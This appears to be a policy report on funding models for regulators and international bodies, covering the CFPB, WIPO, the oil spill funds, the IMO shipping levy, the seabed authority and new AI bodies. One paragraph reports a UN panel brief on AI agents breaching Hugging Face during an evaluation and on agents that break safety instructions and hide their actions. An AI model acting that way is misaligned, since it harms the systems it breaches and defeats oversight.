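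In November 2025 the Justice Department went further and concluded that the bureau could take no money while the Federal Reserve was making a loss. The 2010 law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department's lawyers read as profits, as Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* explains. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022, mainly because it was paying banks more interest than it earned on its bonds.

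Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends the argument, contending that reading "earnings" as all revenue creates a constitutional problem of its own. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* reports that the bureau had long asked for money even when the Federal Reserve was running a loss. Officials began treating the losses as an obstacle only when the bureau's own head wanted to shrink the agency.

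Jackson ruled on 30 December that "earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve earned, and called the new theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune (2025)). Vought requested funding in January. In March 2026, Judge Edward Davila held in a separate case that the bureau's director must by law request the money and has no authority to decide whether the Federal Reserve has earnings (American Banker's *Federal court rules against CFPB in funding lawsuit*).

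Davila's order has no end date, but it tells the bureau to request "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary" (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026)). A director who thinks the bureau should do very little can therefore ask for very little, and someone would have to go back to court to argue that the sum was too small. Congress could instead have told the Federal Reserve to pay a fixed amount every quarter without a request, but a hostile director could still have left the money unspent.

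## International bodies financed by levies and user fees

An international body can charge firms only if states agree by treaty to let it, whereas a national regulator can do so because a legislature has made payment compulsory. States have agreed to charges on patent applications, oil shipments and carbon credits. They came close to agreeing on a much larger charge on emissions from ships before the United States threatened to punish governments that voted for it.

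### Patent applicants pay for WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, runs services for people who want to protect an invention, trade mark or design in many countries at once. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an inventor who files one international application keeps the right to seek patents in more than 150 countries. National patent offices still decide whether to grant them.

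WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* puts its income for the two years at 945 million Swiss francs:

| Source | Million francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patent fees | 717.7 | 76% |
| Trade mark fees | 168.3 | 18% |
| Design fees | 17.1 | 2% |
| Members' dues | 35.2 | 4% |
| Other | 6.7 | 1% |

WIPO expects about 560,000 international patent applications over the two years, so each brings in roughly 1,280 francs. Members owe dues in multiples of a unit worth 45,579 francs a year. The United States, in the top class at 25 units, owes about 1.14 million francs a year. That is less than 0.25 per cent of WIPO's income, whereas the United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. In 2017 WIPO proposed cutting its members' dues by 10 per cent to ease the strain on their budgets (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017).

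Chinese applicants filed about 70,000 of the 274,000 international patent applications made in 2024, more than American (54,000) or Japanese (48,000) applicants. If fees are proportional to filings, Chinese applicants also paid the most. But the money comes from thousands of firms that file for their own business reasons, so a government that wanted to use their fees as leverage would have to stop its own companies from protecting their inventions abroad.

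The March 2020 election of WIPO's director-general suggests that the fees paid by Chinese applicants do not buy China influence. Chinese applicants had overtaken American ones in 2019, but China's candidate lost to Daren Tang of Singapore by 55 votes to 28. The United States had campaigned against the Chinese candidate, although its dues were too small for withholding them to be a threat.

Fee income therefore protects WIPO from members that withhold contributions, but members can still use their votes as leverage because they approve the budget, set the fees and elect the director-general. In 2015 the United States held up agreement on the budget because it objected to spending patent fees on a separate system that protects regional product names, such as those of cheeses and wines. That system will earn only 250,000 francs in 2026 and 2027. The United States argued that the fees belong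 to the people who pay them, which would leave WIPO little freedom to spend its largest source of income on anything other than the patent system. More recent disputes concern technical assistance, the transparency of the budget and the participation of Indigenous peoples. Izquierdo complains in *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* that the budget committee left all of these unresolved.

WIPO also depends heavily on patent application fees. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that WIPO was looking for other sources of revenue, but trade mark fees have hardly grown as a share of income since 2017, when they made up 16.9 per cent. WIPO now expects 5 per cent fewer patent applications than it had planned for in 2024 and 2025. It can probably absorb the shortfall, since it still budgets for a small surplus.

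An inspectorate would find WIPO's fee model hard to copy because few firms would volunteer to pay for an inspection. WIPO's applicants want the service they pay for, and WIPO is paid whether or not a national office grants the patent.

### An invoice for every large oil receiver

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) in London pay people and governments for damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover it. They consist of the 1992 Fund and a Supplementary Fund for states that want more cover. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the system as "funded by oil industry, managed by governments".

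The Funds pay compensation, and their experts check whether claimants such as fishermen or hotel owners really lost money. The companies that finance the Funds would presumably like them to pay out less. But the Funds do not inspect tankers or rate oil companies, so these companies have no licence or safety rating at stake.

A company owes contributions if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a calendar year, according to IOPC Funds (2021). Its government must report the company's name and tonnage by 30 April of the following year. The member states decide how much money the Funds need, the secretariat divides that sum by the total tonnage, and each company receives an invoice. The money never passes through a national treasury. National law requires companies to pay, and in Britain the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* makes the importer liable.

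The rates in IOPC Funds (2025) show how much a company that received 10 million tonnes of oil in each relevant year had to pay by 1 March 2026. The General Fund covers administration and smaller claims. Each major spill has its own fund, named after the ship, and companies pay into it according to how much oil they received in the year before the spill.

| Charge | Year of oil receipts | Rate per tonne | Company's bill |
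|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | 2024 | £0.0055355 | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* | 2017 | £0.0042006 | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* | 2022 | £0.0034586 | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* | 2023 | £0.0104126 | £104,126 |
| Total | | £0.0236073 | £236,073 |

The levy comes to about a third of a penny per barrel, too little to be worth contesting. Companies owed £34.5 million in total, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*.

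The levy rises and falls with the claims. The General Fund needed £5.5 million for 2022, £13 million for 2024 and £8 million for 2025. If a spill costs less than expected, the companies get the difference back, as they did when the Funds returned £7.3 million left over from the *Hebei Spirit* spill in South Korea (IOPC Funds (2023)). Administration costs £5.9 million a year. The 1992 Fund keeps £19 million in working capital, enough to pay more than three years of administrative costs if none of it goes to claims.

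### What happens when a state does not report

The weak point is the yearly report, because the Funds cannot bill a company they do not know about. If a government failed to report a company's 10 million tonnes and the secretariat left them out, the total for the General Fund would fall from 1,445 million tonnes to 1,435 million. Every other company's rate would rise by 0.7 per cent, and together they would pay the missing £55,355. They would hardly notice the increase, so they would put little pressure on the government to report.

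The secretariat fills such gaps with estimates, and its rates are based on tonnage "both reported and estimated". The treaty also makes a state liable for any loss caused by its failure to report. If a government is two or more years behind with its reports, the 1992 Fund delays paying that government's own claims after a spill, though it still pays private victims. The stricter Supplementary Fund pays nobody for a spill in a state that has not reported, and the refusal becomes permanent if the state does not catch up within a year of a warning.

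The Supplementary Fund also makes every member state contribute, by treating each as having received at least one million tonnes of contributing oil. If a state received less, its government must pay the contribution on the difference. IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026) reports ten states below that minimum.

Direct collection does not help if banks refuse to move the money. Sanctions have prevented payments from Iran, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*, and the Funds have waived interest on the debt.

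States join to get cover for oil spills, since the Funds pay only for damage in member states. A country with a long coast is therefore protected while its oil importers pay very little. The system has worked for more than 45 years without two of the world's largest oil importers. The United States has its own national fund, and China belongs to the 1992 Fund only for Hong Kong.

### A share of carbon credits that lost their value

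The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help developing countries cope with climate change, had an even simpler way of collecting money. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a project that cut emissions in a developing country could earn one credit for each tonne cut. Companies in richer countries bought these credits to meet their own limits. The registry kept 2 per cent of a project's credits for the Fund before releasing the rest, so nobody could pay late. The World Bank then sold the Fund's share on its behalf. Projects in the least developed countries were exempt from the levy.

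A project that earned 100,000 credits gave up 2,000 of them. At about €12 a credit, a typical price in 2010, selling them brought the Fund €24,000. By 2013 the price had fallen to around €0.40, and 2,000 credits brought €800. Recession had reduced European companies' need for credits while the supply kept growing, and the European Union restricted credits from new projects after 2012. The Fund earned nearly $190 million from credits between 2009 and the end of 2012, but only about $10 million over the next several years.

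The Fund lost its income because it depended on a price that it couldn't control, not because any government had withheld money or left the scheme. It then had to turn to voluntary contributions. In 2024 governments pledged about $133 million, less than half of its $300 million target.

The Paris Agreement's new crediting system raises the share from 2 to 5 per cent, but a fall in the price of credits could outweigh the increase. If the price fell by as much as it did between 2010 and 2013, a 5 per cent share would bring in only a twelfth of what 2 per cent had brought in before the fall. A separate part of the agreement lets governments trade emission reductions directly with each other, and encourages but does not oblige them to contribute to adaptation.

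A fixed charge per credit would have given a steadier income at first. But by 2013 a charge of €0.50 would have exceeded the price of a credit, so projects would have stopped claiming credits and the Fund would have earned nothing from the charge. A levy on a physical quantity that people will keep using, such as oil, is safer than one on a market that governments created and can allow to shrink.

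### How the shipping charge would work

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for ships, tried something similar on a far larger scale. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes pay for part of their greenhouse gas emissions. These ships produce 85 per cent of the sector's carbon dioxide, according to IMO (2025).

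Each year a ship would report its fuel's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, including those from producing the fuel. The framework would compare this figure with two limits that tighten over time. In 2028 the easier limit would be 4 per cent below the current average of 93.3 grams per megajoule, and the stricter one 17 per cent below it. The ship would pay $380 for each tonne above the easier limit and $100 for each tonne between the two, according to Gabbatiss (2025), in *Q&A*.

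A ship that burns around 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel oil a year uses about 400 million megajoules. Its bill for 2028 would look like this:

| Emissions | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the easier limit | 1,493 | $380 | $567,000 |
| Between the limits | 4,852 | $100 | $485,000 |
| Below the stricter limit | 30,976 | None | None |
| Total | 37,320 | | $1,052,000 |

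The ship would emit 83 per cent of its greenhouse gases free of charge and pay an average of $28 a tonne across all its emissions. The owner could reduce the bill by buying surplus units from a cleaner ship to cover emissions above the easier limit. Pacific island states had wanted a levy of at least $150 on every tonne, which would have cost the same ship about $5.6 million.

The rest of the money would go directly into an international fund, and a registry would track each ship's payments. Researchers at University College London expected the fund to receive $11–12 billion a year in its first three years, more than three times the UN's proposed regular budget for 2027. They thought this would not be enough for everything the fund was meant to do. Rewards for ships using the cleanest fuels could alone cost $12–24 billion in the early 2030s.

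None of this money was for inspectors. IMO leaves enforcement to its member states, which must check the ships on their own registers and may inspect foreign ships in their ports. The charge is relevant to oversight bodies because it shows how much an international levy could raise and how governments can stop one.

### How governments postponed the charge

The IMO usually decides by consensus, but Saudi Arabia called for a vote in April 2025 and lost by 63 to 16. China, India, Brazil and the European Union supported the framework. Twenty-five countries abstained, including Pacific island states that thought the framework too weak. The United States had walked out of the talks earlier that week.

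After approval, adopting the framework still required two thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant treaty, not counting abstentions. The April vote, with 80 per cent in favour, would have met that threshold. The rules would take effect about 16 months after adoption, unless a third of the parties objected or the objectors' fleets made up half of the world's tonnage.

On 10 October 2025, days before the adoption meeting, the American government threatened countries that supported the framework with sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025). A week later Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Another 21 countries abstained and eight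 did not attend. The motion needed only a simple majority, so opponents could delay the framework without having to defeat it in the adoption vote.

Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some countries that had supported the framework in April, including China, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, EU members with large shipping industries, abstained. If four of the 57 had voted against the delay, the motion would have failed, so the American threats may well have decided the outcome. But they may not explain every changed vote. China has resisted many American tariffs, and Singapore argued that the members needed more time to avoid a split.

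The IMO charges its members mainly according to the size of their registered fleets, so Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands pay the most. The United States therefore had little to gain by withholding its dues and threatened the members' trade instead. A different funding formula would have offered no protection against these threats or against the sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

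The companies that would pay the charge were not its main opponents. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents more than 80 per cent of commercial ships, had supported a levy of its own design at $20 a tonne. Shipowners can pass a charge on to their customers as long as their competitors pay it too, and they want to know which fuels to build ships for. Oil-exporting states cannot pass on their losses in the same way, because the charge is meant to make ships buy less of their product.

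### The talks in late 2026

The two sides remained divided after the delay. In early 2026 the US State Department drafted a message to other members saying that the best course was to "end consideration" of the framework, according to E&E News. When the IMO's environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December, members did not reconvene the session due to vote on adoption. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, argued that forcing a decision could make later work on guidelines and certification harder (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

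The members instead approved an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two limits with a single one, at least in the early years, but does not specify how strict that limit would be or when it would split in two. A new option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund.

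This option would turn a levy into something close to earmarking. A company that broke the limit could choose the project, own part of it and earn a return. One delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would go to profitable projects and that small island states would benefit last. Checking whether a company had made a real investment would also be much harder than checking whether it had paid a bill.

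Even this compromise is not settled. *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that substantive changes must go back to governments for six months before the members can adopt them. Talks will resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October. Any charge would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and the first year of compliance would be 2030 (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026). The London researchers estimate that the fund would have received $22–24 billion in the two lost years. Tuvalu has talked of taking the matter to the International Court of Justice, but the Court could not set up a levy for states that refuse one.

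### A regulator that would earn money from mining

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, decides who may explore for and extract minerals in the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It must also protect the marine environment from the mining it permits. For now, its money comes mostly from members' dues, along with fees from the firms and state bodies that hold its exploration contracts. It has not yet authorised commercial mining, and in mid-2025 its members were still arguing over the rules.

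Once mining starts, the International Seabed Authority will collect royalties. Under the law of the sea treaty and a 1994 agreement on how to apply it, members pay the Authority's running costs only until it has enough income from other sources. The Authority covers those costs first and shares what is left among countries. Its budget is roughly $13 million a year. A mine that produced $1 billion of metal a year and paid a 2 per cent royalty would bring in $20 million a year, more than the Authority now spends. If the Authority refused the mine's application, it would receive only the application fee.

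The Authority would have a worse conflict of interest than the FDA, whose fees give it little financial reason to approve a drug. The Authority's royalties would grow with every mine it approved and every tonne the mine produced. Its member states would also have a reason to favour mining, because they would no longer owe dues and might get a share of the profits. The treaty also provides for the Authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

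The voting rules also favour approval. A commission of experts reviews each application, and if it recommends approval, the Authority's 36-member Council can reject the application only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its interest groups. Dozens of governments want a pause or a ban on deep-sea mining, so the money has not led all members to support it. But members would find it easier to reject applications if the regulator's budget didn't depend on the decision. They could pay for regulation from dues or fixed fees and put all royalties into a separate fund.

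A mining company may also be able to avoid the Authority. The United States has never joined it, and in April 2025 Donald Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, applied for one. If other governments accept such permits, the Authority will have to compete for the firms it regulates, much as American bank supervisors can lose a bank to another supervisor.

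### When an international levy works

Four features made the oil levy durable. Few companies pay it, probably hundreds. The oil is easy to measure because ports and customs offices already record how much arrives. The Funds collect from the companies directly, and states have a reason to join.

| Charge | Payers | Base | Collection | Why states would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil levy | Large oil receivers | Tonnes received by sea | Invoice to each company | Compensation for spills |
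| Carbon-credit share | Emission-cutting projects | Credits issued | Registry keeps a share | Access to the credit market |
| Shipping charge | Owners of large ships | Fuel and its emissions | Ships pay into a fund | A shared benefit, with higher costs for trade |
| Seabed royalties | A few mining firms | Metal extracted | Firms pay the Authority | A possible share of the proceeds |

A levy with few payers is cheap to collect and evasion is easy to spot, but the body it funds can also depend more on each payer. A company that receives 10 million tonnes of oil supplies less than 1 per cent of the General Fund's levy, so the Fund doesn't need to worry about offending it. The Seabed Authority, by contrast, might begin with a single mine and depend on one firm for all its royalties. A body can cope with thousands of payers if they come to it for a service and pay when they apply, as they do at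 WIPO.

Direct collection protects a body from governments that pay their dues late, but not from governments that oppose the levy itself. That protection would matter just as much for a charge on computing power. The shipping charge would have been hard to escape because it was to apply to ships under any flag, and if a state stayed out, its ships would still have paid when they called at other countries' ports. This probably made the opposition fiercer, because the United States and Saudi Arabia could not protect their interests just by staying out. This problem did not arise with the oil levy, because a country that dislikes it can stay out and lose only its cover.

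## How the first international AI bodies are financed

Two new international bodies devoted to AI rely on borrowed staff, gifts and, in one case, planned dues. No international levy pays for AI oversight yet. One body is a United Nations scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI for governments. The other is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states signed up to in Shanghai in July 2026 and which is supposed to spread AI technology and coordinate rules. Neither body has the power to inspect AI companies or make them disclose anything.

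### A UN panel without its own budget

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and can publish shorter briefs when they see a need. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel does not set rules or enforce standards.

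The resolution provided no new money. At a UN press conference that February, a South African reporter read out paragraph 10, an instruction to the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", and pointed out that there were none. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". He also expected members to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules, and later that year they partly did both.

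A UN office for digital technology coordinates the panel's secretariat, and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, supply some of its staff. The UN's cash shortage therefore affects the panel too.

The panel also receives gifts from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the panel for naming these donors without publishing the amounts, the conditions or its members' declarations of interest. The article adds that this is not evidence of capture. But without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the largest donor gave a third of the money or nearly all of it.

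Losing the gifts would probably slow the panel but not stop it, because its members do most of their work in two or three online meetings a week. In June 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly that a retreat in Madrid had been vital to finishing the first report on time. He asked governments to keep paying for such meetings (automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

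The three donor governments have less at stake than some other governments would. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Neither the United States nor China is a donor.

### Who checks the members' interests?

Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The FAQ doesn't mention what happens after disclosure, such as whether a member with a conflict has to sit out a discussion.

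The resolution on the UN's AI panel set out no process for writing the panel's rules of procedure, partly because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives this explanation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

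Governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and Tech Policy Press considers this a worse threat to the panel's independence than its funding. The AI panel seems freer from government control, since its members had full discretion over their report and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The UN did not go that far, and the panel's members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Ukraine objected to a member nominated by Russia, saying he had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints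 Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly that it had felt the influence of governments and of a "heavily industry-funded field". Banning all ties to AI companies would have kept out people who know how those companies build their models. Requiring members to step aside when the panel discusses their employer would exclude much less expertise.

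Disclosure also does little good if nobody looks at a person's roles together. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes Bengio's roles in British AI policy. He chaired a report for the British government, and in 2025 the government gave notice of a non-competitive £720,000 contract for the research institute he founded. He also joined the advisory board of a programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed but asks who checks how they interact. The UN panel's members also have many outside roles, though the article isn't about that panel.

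### The Byline Times allegations

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and named OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The acknowledgement matters because the UN had presented the panel as fully independent. But a conflict of interest is a reason to worry about bias, and it can exist without changing any finding. The alleged link is also indirect, because it runs through a donor with a stake in a company rather than through the company itself. The two members employed by Google and Microsoft have a more obvious tie to the industry than a shared donor would create.

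The panel's criticism of OpenAI is some evidence against leniency. Four days before the article appeared, the panel published a brief on how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

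One harsh brief doesn't prove that the panel is independent of its donors, though. Some people who have financed AI companies also finance research into the dangers of AI, and they might welcome a brief about loss of control. Donations could therefore influence which risks the panel writes about, even if they never soften its wording. Checking this would require the members' declarations and the size of each gift, both of which the UN could publish.

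### Postal classes in Shanghai

China promoted WAICO and will host it. The 29 states that signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and most members of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN. According to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, its civilian functions include matching supply and demand for AI among members, building skills, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software.

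Article 9 of the agreement provides for three kinds of income:

- **Dues.** The Council, in which all the members meet, will set a scale based on each member's contribution class at the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. It may also take account of a country's development and capacity to pay.
- **Gifts.** Governments, international organisations, companies and individuals may contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes.
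- **Project income.** WAICO may keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which presumably means fees for services.

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Each class corresponds to a number of units, from 50 down to half a unit, and a country pays in proportion to its units. Members have traditionally chosen their own class, so a country's class reflects what its government was willing to pay for a postal union, which may have little to do with its wealth or with AI.

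If WAICO copied the classes unchanged and China took the top one, at 50 units, China's share would depend on the classes the other 28 signatories chose. If they averaged five units each, China would owe 50 of 190 units, or 26 per cent. If they averaged two, it would owe 50 of 106, or 47 per cent. The Council could raise China's share further by using its power to adjust for capacity to pay.

As host, China would have influence beyond its dues, because it could offer buildings and staff and would decide who gets a visa. Chinese companies could also make gifts, and neither of the two conditions on gifts limits how much one donor may give. The Council has to try for consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The quorum is 20 of the 29 members, so if only 20 attended, 14 could approve a gift from a Chinese company over the objections of the other six.

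WAICO could start with as few as three members, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras warns that two members would then make a quorum and a single vote could carry a decision. That would happen only if the other member present abstained, but he is right that WAICO could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

WAICO does not inspect anyone, so China has no reason yet to use its funding to soften inspection findings. The funding is more likely to affect which work WAICO does. If China pays most of the budget, it could favour training and standards that help Chinese models spread, much as donors to other bodies earmark money for what interests them. WAICO has no track record against which to test this.

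The arrangement would look much worse if WAICO's members later gave it inspectors. Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency but pays a small share of its budget and has no nuclear power plants. China, by contrast, would be WAICO's host, probably its largest payer and the home of many of the companies to be inspected. If China had a dispute with the inspectors, it could leave on a year's notice. It would still owe its unpaid dues, but few of the other signatories could afford to replace its future contributions.

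### What an AI agency might cost

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates the yearly cost of such a body from the budgets of 20 existing international organisations.

| Main function | Yearly cost | Difficulty that money may not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Forecasts of AI are highly subjective |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million | Governments want to keep control |
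| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | Countries that dominate the chip supply have little reason to share control |
| Managing large-scale risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Each kind of harm needs its own specialists |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies can outbid governments for talent and compute |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack reliable internet |

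Each range covers a factor of ten, so the table is useful only for telling cheap kinds of agency from expensive ones. The UN panel belongs in the first row, which Curl models on the climate panel. The climate panel has a budget of about $10 million, but Curl thinks an AI panel would need more, because its reports would go out of date faster and it could not rely on unpaid experts to keep rewriting them.

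Curl also proposes five funding principles, the first being that dues should follow each member's stake in the organisation. The International Maritime Organization does this by charging countries with large fleets more. An AI inspectorate might measure stake by compute. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, so the United States would pay for three quarters of an agency that mostly inspected American companies. Curl does want a ceiling on dues, and for an AI inspectorate that ceiling would have to be low.

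His second principle is to be patient with members in real difficulty and penalize others that don't pay. When Greece could not afford its fees during its debt crisis, the physics laboratory CERN suspended the fees instead of expelling the country. Among the possible penalties for an AI agency, Curl lists the loss of access to scientific reports, compute and model evaluations. Withholding evaluations would be a mistake for an inspectorate, because a government could then spare its companies from inspection by not paying.

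The third principle is that an agency should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution disappeared. The International Organization for Migration, which got 95 per cent of its 2024 budget from voluntary contributions, could hardly function without them. The principle is sound, but Curl's example, the World Health Organization's supposed fear of losing China's voluntary contributions in 2020, is a poor one because China mostly paid dues.

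Fourth, an agency should have formal rules for earmarked gifts. Curl takes three from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas:

- A project needs a minimum number of donors.
- No donor may supply more than a fixed percentage of a programme's budget.
- The organisation decides in advance which restrictions it will accept. A donor might be allowed to reserve money for vaccines, for example, but not for vaccines made in its own country.

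For an AI inspectorate, the third rule could let a donor pay for tests of whether models help hackers, but not for tests of one rival's models. The UN panel has four known donors, so it might satisfy a rule on the number of donors, but nobody can check whether it meets a cap on contributions until it publishes the amounts. WAICO's two conditions leave nearly everything to the Council's judgement.

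Finally, Curl suggests that an agency earn some of its own income. If laws required 45 leading AI companies to buy audits from it at about $200,000 each, it would collect $9 million a year, which he rounds to $10 million. The $200,000 comes from an American business lobby's estimate that AI audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a serious examination of a frontier model may well cost more. At $2.2 million each, the average that listed American companies spend complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial reporting, the same audits would bring in $99 million.

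### American opposition

Curl's plan works best if the countries that lead in AI join and pay. But the United States considered even the UN's advisory panel an overreach, according to Euronews (2026). Its representative told the General Assembly that it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", the Inquirer reports. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Guterres said the selection had followed an independent review, but the three organisations that carried out the review also supply the panel's secretariat, so the complaint has some basis.

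The American government opposed the panel even though it costs little and has no authority over anyone, so a better funding formula would not answer that objection. The government says it prefers to work with "like-minded nations". Curl describes one way of doing so, a loose network of national AI safety institutes in which each government decides how much to spend. In 2024 the British institute had £100 million and the American one $10 million.

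Curl himself asks why a country would defer to an international AI inspectorate when it and a few allies can set standards and control exports on their own. If the United States stayed out of an agency where it would have owed 25 per cent of the budget, the other members would each have to pay a third more. They could probably afford that, since the International Criminal Court's members have managed without American dues. But most of the leading developers are American, and the agency would have no right to enter their offices.

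American opponents of international AI bodies can also increase the Chinese influence they warn about. The less American money these bodies receive, the larger China's share of their income is likely to be, as has already happened with dues at the World Health Organization.

### A stress test for a $200 million agency

Suppose the United States, or another large payer, joins an agency and later stops paying. The agency costs $200 million a year, well within Curl's range for enforcing standards and close to what the International Atomic Energy Agency spends on safeguards. The state that stops paying owes 25 per cent of this, or $50 million a year. The agency has a reserve of $100 million, equal to six months' spending, and does not cut its work.

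| | Missing each year | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One state stops paying its 25 per cent | $50 million | 2 years |
| The agency also loses a matching payment of equal size | $100 million | 1 year |
| No payer owes more than 10 per cent, and one stops | $20 million | 5 years |
| The same, with the loss of a matching payment | $40 million | 2.5 years |

The second row shows what a matching rule like the World Anti-Doping Agency's could do. It would also apply to an agency without matching if the United States and China each owed a quarter of the budget and both stopped paying.

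Two years of cover would last only half of an American president's four-year term. To outlast a president who refused to pay throughout, the agency would need $200 million in reserve, a full year's budget. The reserve would run out sooner if other members paid late, as some do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. If their $150 million arrived only on 1 July each year, the reserve would be empty by the end of June. The July payments would cover the rest of the year and leave $50 million, so the agency would run out of money at the end of the following March, after 15 months.

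A 10 per cent cap on each state's share more than doubles the life of the reserve, but the other members have to make up the difference. If one state's dues fall from $50 million to $20 million, the others' combined dues rise by a fifth, from $150 million to $180 million. If two states would each have owed a quarter of the budget without the cap, the others' dues rise from $100 million to $160 million. Smaller countries may decide that this much independence is too expensive.

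Applying the same 10 per cent cap to gifts can leave the agency with less money. If it has $150 million from other sources and a foundation offers $50 million, it can accept only $16.7 million, which is 10 per cent of the resulting $166.7 million total. It could accept more of the remaining $33.3 million only as other donors gave more. The cap would also need to count related donors as one, because five companies from the same country could each give 10 per cent, and their government could press all five to stop if it disliked the agency.

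An endowment protects the agency differently, because the agency spends only the investment income and keeps the capital. At 4 per cent a year, a cautious rate for a fund meant to last, replacing the missing $50 million would take an endowment of $1.25 billion, more than six years of the agency's budget. Funding the whole agency would take $5 billion. As an endowment, the $100 million reserve would yield only $4 million a year.

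A smaller fund could still help. Suppose the agency had a $500 million endowment as well as the reserve, and normally reinvested the $20 million it could spend each year. If the 25 per cent payer stopped paying, spending that income instead would cut the annual gap to $30 million, and the reserve would last 40 months instead of 24. If the agency also lost a matching payment, the reserve would last 15 months instead of 12.

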